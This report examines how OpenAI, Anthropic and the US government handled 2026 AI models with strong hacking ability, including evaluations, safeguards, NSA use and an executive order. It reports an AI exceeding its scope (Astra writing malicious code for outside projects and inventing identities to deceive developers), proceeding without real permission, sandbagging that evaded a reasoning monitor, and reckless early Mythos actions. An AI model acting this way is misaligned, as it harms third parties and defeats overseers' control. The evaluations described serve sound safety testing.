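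The expert-supervised exercises come closest to the framework's definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public version. Astra was then asked to adapt the attack to the public version and succeeded after another 12 hours. In a similar exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

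These results are impressive but do not quite meet the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular also saw zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The framework lets OpenAI weigh all the evidence together, and the company decided that this was enough. A safety official who must assume danger until a test rules it out would agree, but a buyer who needed a guaranteed way into hardened networks would not, especially as Astra averaged only 52% on Irregular's short evasion tasks, compared with 100% on those for finding flaws and simulating network attacks.

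### Whether Astra stayed within its permitted scope

AISI, the British testing institute, tested whether Astra would keep to its assigned targets. The institute built simulations of a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system.

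According to OpenAI, when the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for open-source projects that were not part of the challenge. In some cases it invented identities to deceive their developers, or made useful contributions first to win their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

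The same results also cover requests for permission. Astra often asked the user before taking certain actions (81%), but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning described the messages as automated. The 27% figure is not the overall rate of misbehavior, and OpenAI's summary does not specify which runs the two percentages cover.

A clear instruction cut the rate about thirtyfold. Two violations in 500 runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, by the method used earlier for simulated attacks. That would be tolerable for a few supervised tests, but less so for an agent that runs thousands of times against other people's networks. AISI also found that Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges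 that nothing is real, the 12% rate overstates the danger. AISI was still studying this, and noted that other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

OpenAI's own test gave a more reassuring result. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test system that a model could reach only by attacking something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. The two tests covered different temptations, so they do not contradict each other, but AISI's finding shows that one clean result establishes little about a model's restraint in general.

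Outside evaluators played an important part in the release, but they had limited time and no say in the decision. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often generated statements that it was being tested. AISI could not finish its tests of how well monitors could supervise Astra as an agent. OpenAI published both sets of findings, including the unflattering ones, in its own document. AISI is a government body and does not answer to OpenAI, but it depended on the company for access before release.

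### The safeguards on the public model

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to guard against malicious users and against the model taking harmful action that nobody requested. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests written to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems scan conversations and block dangerous answers when the model fails to refuse. The company can also make Astra more restrictive for accounts that look risky, and suspend or ban users. Four private companies tried to defeat these protections and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious breach. OpenAI's own automated search did find some new ones, which the company then addressed.

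OpenAI extended to customers a monitoring system like its internal one, to catch the model misbehaving on its own. The monitor reads Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

This system relies partly on reasoning that Astra has become better at controlling. OpenAI told the model to get answers wrong on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company concedes that it would probably be unable to catch such underperformance reliably. This does not undermine the Critical finding, since Astra's scores were high, but it does make it harder to trust a future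 model that scores just below a threshold. (OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted on capability tests, and it found no sign that the model can hide long, complex reasoning inside innocent text.)

### Who received the strongest cyber functions

Refusals that stop criminals also stop security staff, who may need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI addresses this with tiered access, an idea it announced in December 2025. By the time of GPT-5.5, it offered ordinary access, fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and a specialized cyber model for authorized offensive testing. In August 2026 it split the program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with the company's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more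 sensitive tasks.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For requests to act as an attacker in an authorized test of someone's defenses, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which presumably fall outside the tier's purpose. The underlying model has the same ability in all these cases, but OpenAI limits how much of it each customer can use.

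At launch, however, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cyber work and said that Daybreak Blue would follow. A later OpenAI help page, which covers GPT-6 Sol, still lists Astra under standard safeguards and not among its examples of models with fewer refusals. The most permissive product OpenAI had announced by then was GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak Red. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, GPT-5.6-Cyber can find zero-days and link several exploits into one attack. It is based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, so customers who wanted the fewest restrictions had to accept a weaker model.

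Civilian customers also wanted fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across leading AI models. OpenAI says Astra's launch safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately intends. Civilian customers can therefore also have legitimate reasons to see a safeguard as a defect.

### Government users under the framework

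The Preparedness Framework has no separate rule for government users that would exempt a defense ministry from the Critical safeguards or hold it to stricter ones. It mentions the US government mainly as a source of advice, and military systems as something a Critical model might hack.

A government sale would probably rest on what the framework calls trust-based access. OpenAI can argue that the people who receive a model will not use it in ways that risk severe harm, and can support this with identity checks and special usage policies. The framework treats misalignment separately, so vetting the customer would not be enough for a model that might go beyond its assigned targets. If a ministry wanted refusals removed, OpenAI should also review the sale again, because the framework applies again when a significant change in how the company deploys a model makes earlier safety reports out of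 date. Outsiders might never see that review, since the framework allows OpenAI to redact or summarize what it publishes.

In practice, governments seem to have gained access by much the same route as companies. In April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defenders. *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI has since listed a separate application form for governments, though the criteria may be the same. OpenAI says the users at its 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces include defense organizations. But Daybreak's stated purpose is authorized defense, which includes attacking systems whose owners have agreed to a test. Breaking into a foreign network would need some other justification, and the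 framework does not explain how OpenAI would judge it.

### A trigger for safeguards or a milestone

The best evidence that the threshold worked comes from comparing Astra with the other GPT-6 models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released on September 22, as High but not Critical. It gave them the same safeguards as their predecessors and let Daybreak Blue users access them with fewer refusals. Astra got more monitoring and stricter controls during development, and OpenAI initially limited its advanced cyber functions to a small test group. The rating therefore affected what customers could buy, and it took up OpenAI's computing power and time.

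There is also evidence that OpenAI advertised Critical capability as a milestone. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's perfect ExploitBench score alongside its results in mathematics, although according to the system card, flaws in the training data may have inflated that score. The score helped to justify extra safeguards, but OpenAI also used it as a selling point, even though the version it offered most buyers would refuse to write the kind of exploits that the benchmark tests.

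The release itself is weak evidence of failure, because the framework always allowed OpenAI to sell a Critical model with sufficient safeguards. A more serious problem is that OpenAI had not published in advance what those safeguards must achieve, so outsiders could not say which test result would have kept Astra off the market. The people who decided that the safeguards were sufficient also worked for OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model. There is clear evidence that the threshold changed how OpenAI developed and sold Astra, but much less that it could have stopped the sale.

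All this happened without a military contract, so a high score in an advertisement or a customer who wants fewer refusals is not enough evidence that a military buyer weakened a threshold. A fair comparison would be between a military version and the version for vetted civilian defenders, not the public one.

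## Claude Mythos and the National Security Agency

On April 7, 2026, five months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organizations. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, although the company's main safety policy had no cyber threshold. The same ability made the model attractive to the National Security Agency (NSA), which was one of the selected organizations, according to press reports. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American military networks.

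### What the April evaluations found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to look for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked Mythos Preview in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and left it to work. They ran many copies at once, each focused on a different file, and used a final copy to check whether the reported flaws were real and important.

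Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a complete, working attack by morning.

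The model did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Anthropic ran the first three tests below. The fourth is the simulated corporate network that AISI built.

| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a description, with one try at each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in 250 attempts |
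| OSS-Fuzz | Crash open-source programs as severely as possible, from about 7,000 starting points | No complete takeovers | 10 complete takeovers |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network | 16 steps on average | 22 steps on average |

The Firefox result is limited in scope because almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, and the test left out the sandbox that protects the real browser. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. It could exploit four different flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

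The zero-days are stronger evidence of ability, since a model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about. But outsiders could not easily check them in April. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it can later prove it had them. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

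The AI Security Institute's (AISI) independent study, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

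Some people thought the alarm was excessive. In May, Reuters quoted a researcher with early access who said AI tools for hunting flaws had been available for "months if not years". That may be true, but Anthropic was more worried about AI exploiting flaws than finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared models on about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

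### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the skills that make Mythos Preview useful to defenders could also speed up attacks if the model were "broadly available". *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the biggest concern in internal tests was the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but fear that attackers could benefit first. Anthropic limited the release to give defenders a head start.

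Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing. About 50 organizations took part at first. By June, about 150 organizations, including NATO and Australia's signals intelligence agency, were taking part in more than 15 countries. The program's terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, and the system card specifies "defensive cybersecurity purposes only".

Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully instead of blocking their requests. Automated classifiers watched for three kinds of activity:

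- uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms
- risky uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing exploits
- common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws

For Glasswing partners, the classifiers monitored these uses but did not block them. In models for general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second.

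Anthropic later did something similar with two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber work, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request, so Fable 5 performs about as well as that model on cyber tasks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher, though only modestly above Mythos Preview.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold

Anthropic's main safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. A footnote in the system card states that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy itself bears this out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, five days before the announcement, and has four capability thresholds:

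- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- helping expert teams to make new ones that could be far deadlier than COVID-19
- having the access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams

None of them concerns hacking. The fourth mentions weapons development as one field of research, but Anthropic's tests for it cover only AI research for now.

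Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave hacking a minor role. The October 2024 version described cyber operations as a capability that would "require significant investigation", according to the critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic promised to study the subject but set no level at which it had to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy on February 24. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the new policy dropped cyber operations entirely, although OpenAI and Google both treat them as a core test. He suggested that Anthropic may have done so because its models would pass every test.

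On February 24, Anthropic also made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. The company dropped the category just as it began to use its most capable hacking model, but there is no public evidence that the model's hacking ability influenced the rewrite.

The February revision also made the remaining thresholds less binding. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold needed specified safeguards. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. It reasons that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz sees almost no meaningful commitments left on model releases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, is more favorable and argues that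 it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not honor.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic that covers extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. This threshold may belong to the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic uses to meet its legal obligations. The system card, however, gives the test results themselves as the reason for the limited release and cites no threshold.

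Withholding Mythos Preview was therefore a separate decision. Version 3.1 makes explicit that Anthropic may pause development or release even when the policy does not require it. The company used this freedom cautiously in April, and arguably did more than a binding threshold would have required, since OpenAI's framework allowed OpenAI to sell Astra to the public. But the same freedom let Anthropic decide who would get the model. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, two further revisions in April and May changed the rules on outside review and the threshold for new biological weapons, among other things. The history does not list a cyber threshold among the changes in either revision.

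Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, but the policy had no cyber threshold that a contract for hacking work could breach. The sabotage threshold is more relevant to a government customer. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, but writes that it may later apply to systems "deployed within government". An agency that relied heavily on Mythos and gave it access to sensitive networks would nearly fit that description.

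Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish an analysis when it "publicly" deploys a much more capable model, but does not define "publicly". *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke this rule, because some partners had the model for weeks before April 7. If early access for large technology companies did not count as public deployment, a classified installation presumably would not either.

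### What the NSA did with Mythos

Almost everything known about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources. Axios reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA was among the first organizations in Project Glasswing, tried the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began to explore offensive uses.

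The evidence for the last step is a *Financial Times* report from early June. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. They were "forward-deployed", meaning placed with a customer to help it use a product, and their job was to guide the agency's staff and customize models for specific applications. One person close to the situation said Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

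Later retellings went further. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, wrote that the engineers were there to help the agency use the model for offensive operations, but noted that their role in live operations was unclear. The person quoted by the *Financial Times* had described what the model could be good for, which is weaker evidence than an account of what the NSA had done.

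Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* summarizes further details that the *New York Times* later reported. Current and former officials said that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

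| Activity | What news organizations reported | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customization | About six Anthropic engineers helped NSA staff and adapted models to particular uses | Whether the engineers retrained a model or only built tools and instructions around it |
| Tests on American systems | The NSA looked for flaws in its own and Microsoft's systems, and tested military defenses | What the NSA found, and whether it told Microsoft |
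| Tests concerning foreign networks | The NSA evaluated whether Mythos could identify weaknesses in four countries' networks | Whether the model connected to those networks or worked from copies and earlier intelligence |
| Live operations | One person said that Mythos would be useful for them | Whether the NSA has used Mythos in any |

The third row is the hardest to interpret because the officials' description fits two different activities. An agency could rebuild part of a foreign network in a laboratory and have the model attack the copy, which would be a test in the ordinary sense. It could also scan the real network, which many people would regard as the first stage of an intrusion.

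The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the *Financial Times* report, and Anthropic did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said publicly, "We want access to all the models", but did not name the ones it uses. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test classified networks. The agency's access also depends on decisions elsewhere in the government. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency temporarily lost the model in June because the White House imposed limits during an export-control dispute with Anthropic.

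The clearest result from any government use of Claude Mythos is defensive. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US official who said the model found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a red-team exercise, in which friendly testers play the attacker.

None of these reports describes the NSA using Anthropic's evaluations, or AISI's, as an acceptance test. The published scores probably helped to attract the agency's interest, but the NSA has its own hackers and networks, and could judge the model by trying it. This supports the claim that safety evaluators and military buyers look for the same ability, but not the claim that buyers borrow the evaluators' tests. (The NSA has since gained the power to set the US government's own cyber threshold.)

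### Whether the safeguards changed for the NSA

The public had no access to Mythos Preview, so the NSA's access should be compared with that of the other Glasswing partners. Anthropic had already stopped its classifiers from blocking requests from anyone in the program. A bank or a software company could ask for a working exploit and get one, so the NSA needed no special exemption to do the same. There is no evidence that Anthropic treated its military customer more leniently than its civilian ones in this respect.

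The NSA's searches of its own systems and tests of military networks' defenses fit the "defensive" terms in the system card. Its work on Microsoft's systems could too, if the purpose was to get flaws fixed. Looking for weaknesses in China's networks does not fit easily. If the *New York Times* account is right, either Anthropic gave the NSA broader terms, or the two sides interpreted "defensive" very broadly, or the NSA went beyond its terms.

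Two reports mention a "carve-out", but they may mean different things. Paganini refers to an exemption from the Pentagon's ban on buying from Anthropic, which the Pentagon imposed after labeling the company a supply-chain risk. That exemption relaxed a government rule and is not evidence of any change to safeguards. Defense One writes that the NSA has "carveouts with the company", which could mean the same exemption or a relaxation of Anthropic's own restrictions.

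Anthropic's Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses of its models, still applied to Mythos Preview. The company has made exceptions for governments since June 2024, when it announced that selected agencies could use its models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on other activities, including weapons design and malicious cyber operations. Under those terms, an NSA analyst could use a model to sort through intercepted documents. Breaking into the network they came from goes beyond analysis, though Anthropic might argue that an operation authorized under American law is not "malicious". The NSA's contract may contain a wider exception, but neither side has published the contract.

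Monitoring is the safeguard most likely to have changed. Anthropic's classifiers flag suspicious activity by Glasswing partners, and the company can follow up. On a classified network, Anthropic's ordinary staff could not read the flagged conversations, so the NSA might have to monitor itself. The embedded engineers could do some of the monitoring if they had the necessary clearances and watching for misuse was part of their job, but reports describe their work only as guidance and customization.

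Customization could also have weakened the model's refusals. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, which has no safeguards, in some safety tests. It could in principle supply an agency with a similar model, or train one to accept tasks it would normally refuse. No source reports that Anthropic did either. The argument that the customer was responsible for weaker safeguards therefore rests mainly on the foreign networks, and is more about what the NSA was allowed to do with the model than about how the model behaved.

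### A lawful user with powerful rivals

Supporters can point out that the arrangement is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, since the company worried that broad availability would arm criminals and amateurs. The NSA is a single organization that already employs expert hackers, and it answers to courts, congressional committees and the president. Kosiba said people at the agency will always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI models complies with the law.

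A person close to Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that "the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack", and thought that adversaries were probably building their own AI attack tools. If so, withholding Mythos from the NSA would not keep such tools out of espionage, and would leave American defenders with less practice against them. The flaws in classified systems are a good example of the benefit, since a foreign intelligence service with a similar model might have found them first.

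However, the argument from competition is stronger for defensive tests than for attacks on foreign networks. The NSA can learn how an AI attacker behaves by running one against its own systems. Officials in Beijing could cite Mythos to make the same argument from competition.

Paganini mainly objects to the lack of accountability. Anthropic considered the model too risky for a security researcher to download, yet supplied it to a spy agency with no confirmed public disclosure, legal framework or congressional oversight. Oversight may exist in secret, as it does for much of the NSA's work. But Kosiba's assurance was about surveillance law and the agency's internal rules, which mostly protect Americans' privacy and would not necessarily prevent an operation that was legal in the United States but did serious damage elsewhere.

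Offensive use also conflicts with the purpose of Project Glasswing, which is to find software flaws and get them fixed. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. An agency that wants to break into networks needs some flaws to stay unfixed. If Mythos finds a flaw in software that both American hospitals and Chinese ministries use, the NSA has to choose between reporting it and keeping it secret for later use.

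Keeping secret hacking tools is risky because they can leak. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used one of them. A thief could steal attack tools written by Mythos even if the model stayed on Anthropic's computers. If the NSA had its own copy of the model, the thief might get that too.

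The model's own mistakes are another risk. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to that point, but also writes that the model's rare misaligned actions can be "very concerning" because it is so capable. Early versions took reckless actions to achieve goals users had set. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. That assessment covered Anthropic's own use of the model and the Glasswing program, but an agent inside a hostile network could do more harm by exceeding its instructions.

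There is little sign so far that the NSA's interest has made Anthropic pursue hacking ability for its own sake. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Mythos 5's modest improvement on cyber tests also does not suggest a special effort, but the model came too soon after the NSA began using Mythos to reveal much about the agency's influence.

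## The 2026 executive order that lets the NSA set the cyber threshold

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gives the director of the NSA the leading role in setting a new government threshold for hacking ability. By then the NSA was reportedly trying out Mythos for its own work, so it would be setting a threshold for models it wanted to use, whereas OpenAI had set its cyber threshold for models it wanted to sell.

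### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to carry out section 3. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three officials had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that houses the government's main AI-testing unit.

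Under clause (a), these officials build and maintain a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult a smaller group that does not include NIST: the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials.

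It is unclear exactly what the director determines. Read literally, the phrase means that the director sets the level of the threshold. Defense One takes it to mean that the director decides whether a particular model has passed. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, took it to mean that the director decides when to share the assessments. On any of these readings, the NSA probably has more influence over the threshold than any other agency, because it also helps to build the test.

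Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose which partners receive the model early.

Under clause (b), the 30 days end when the partners receive the model, although commentators often describe the period as a review before public release. The public may have to wait longer, because the clause does not limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too.

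The order states that the partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it states no purpose for the government's own access. Depending on the conditions they agree with the developer, officials might test the model for dangerous abilities or use it to find flaws in federal networks or other parties' networks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises developers to study those conditions carefully before they join.

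Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize a mandatory license, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress, and that the order claims none. But clause (c) applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws already give government departments. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

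### A label with no target and few safeguards

The order does not turn a danger threshold into a procurement specification. It does not require anyone to build a model that reaches the threshold, and it offers no payment or contract for doing so. Section 1 mentions "global AI dominance" and cultivating "advanced AI-enabled capabilities", language that the founders of a superiority-driven program might use, but the order attaches no score or deadline to these aims.

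The order also requires less than OpenAI's framework does. A developer whose model becomes "covered" does not have to add refusals, monitor users or protect the weights better. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that early review would allow developers to repair flaws in time, but section 3 does not require repairs. Its main protection is the staged release, which could give defenders a head start, much as Project Glasswing did. The order does not specify which test result should prevent a general release. The threshold covers only hacking, so the ability to help make biological weapons, or to work unsupervised for weeks, would not make a model "covered".

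A developer might want the label or want to avoid it. Participation could delay a release by up to 30 days, plus however long the partners have the model to themselves, so a company in a hurry has a reason to prefer a low score. But the label would be an official judgment that a model is exceptionally good at hacking. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company that wanted those customers might want the label. It is hard to tell which motive is stronger, because the government has not disclosed which models it has labeled.

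Because the criteria are classified, developers may also find it hard to aim for the threshold or stay below it. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the public will not be able to comment on them, as it usually can on federal standards. A developer that submits several models and learns each result could still work out roughly where the threshold is.

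### Export controls and GPT-5.6

On June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. In practice, it forced Anthropic to withdraw the models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

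On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and said it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Twelve days later, the administration allowed a broad launch.

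Critics on the left and right both concluded that these events had, in effect, created a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the steps amounted to licensing only in combination, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary system of preapproval and attributes the withdrawal of Fable to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the system as arbitrary and as working only after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

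The evidence that the government could delay a release is strong. A company might have won in court, as Just Security's argument suggests, but it would have had to sue a government that was also a customer. (Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but the administration was already in a legal fight with the company over military uses of its models.)

There is much less evidence that the NSA's threshold influenced the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic. When the department acted, the agencies still had 50 days to finish their test, and no public document shows that officials used a draft of it. The export controls also do not fit the idea that military demand weakens restrictions, because the government restricted a powerful hacking model that part of its own military was using.

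### A secret framework

The White House announced that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on September 10.

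In August, the White House told major developers that the framework would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is odd if the main purpose is to find dangerous models before the public gets them. Early testing would matter more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. The developer of a closed model can still add safeguards after release or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June.

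The exclusion makes more sense if the purpose is to give the government early access, because the NSA can download an open-weight model like anyone else. Alternatively, the administration may have wanted to avoid slowing down American open models that compete with Chinese ones, or it may have expected that Chinese developers would never volunteer for a test by an American intelligence agency. The framework itself might show which explanation is right.

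Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has been trying to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, requesting the records on August 7 and suing on September 1. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group wanted the records because the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The government soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two White House technology officials.

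The next answer was a refusal, although the two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, reported in early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), citing national security, confidential business information, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

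Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the letter. One record is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, to September 17.

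These dates suggest that the government was approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework, and possibly before the NSA had a threshold to apply. The index does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI's definition of Critical is public, so anyone can use it to dispute Astra's rating, but only a small group can check the government's label in this way.

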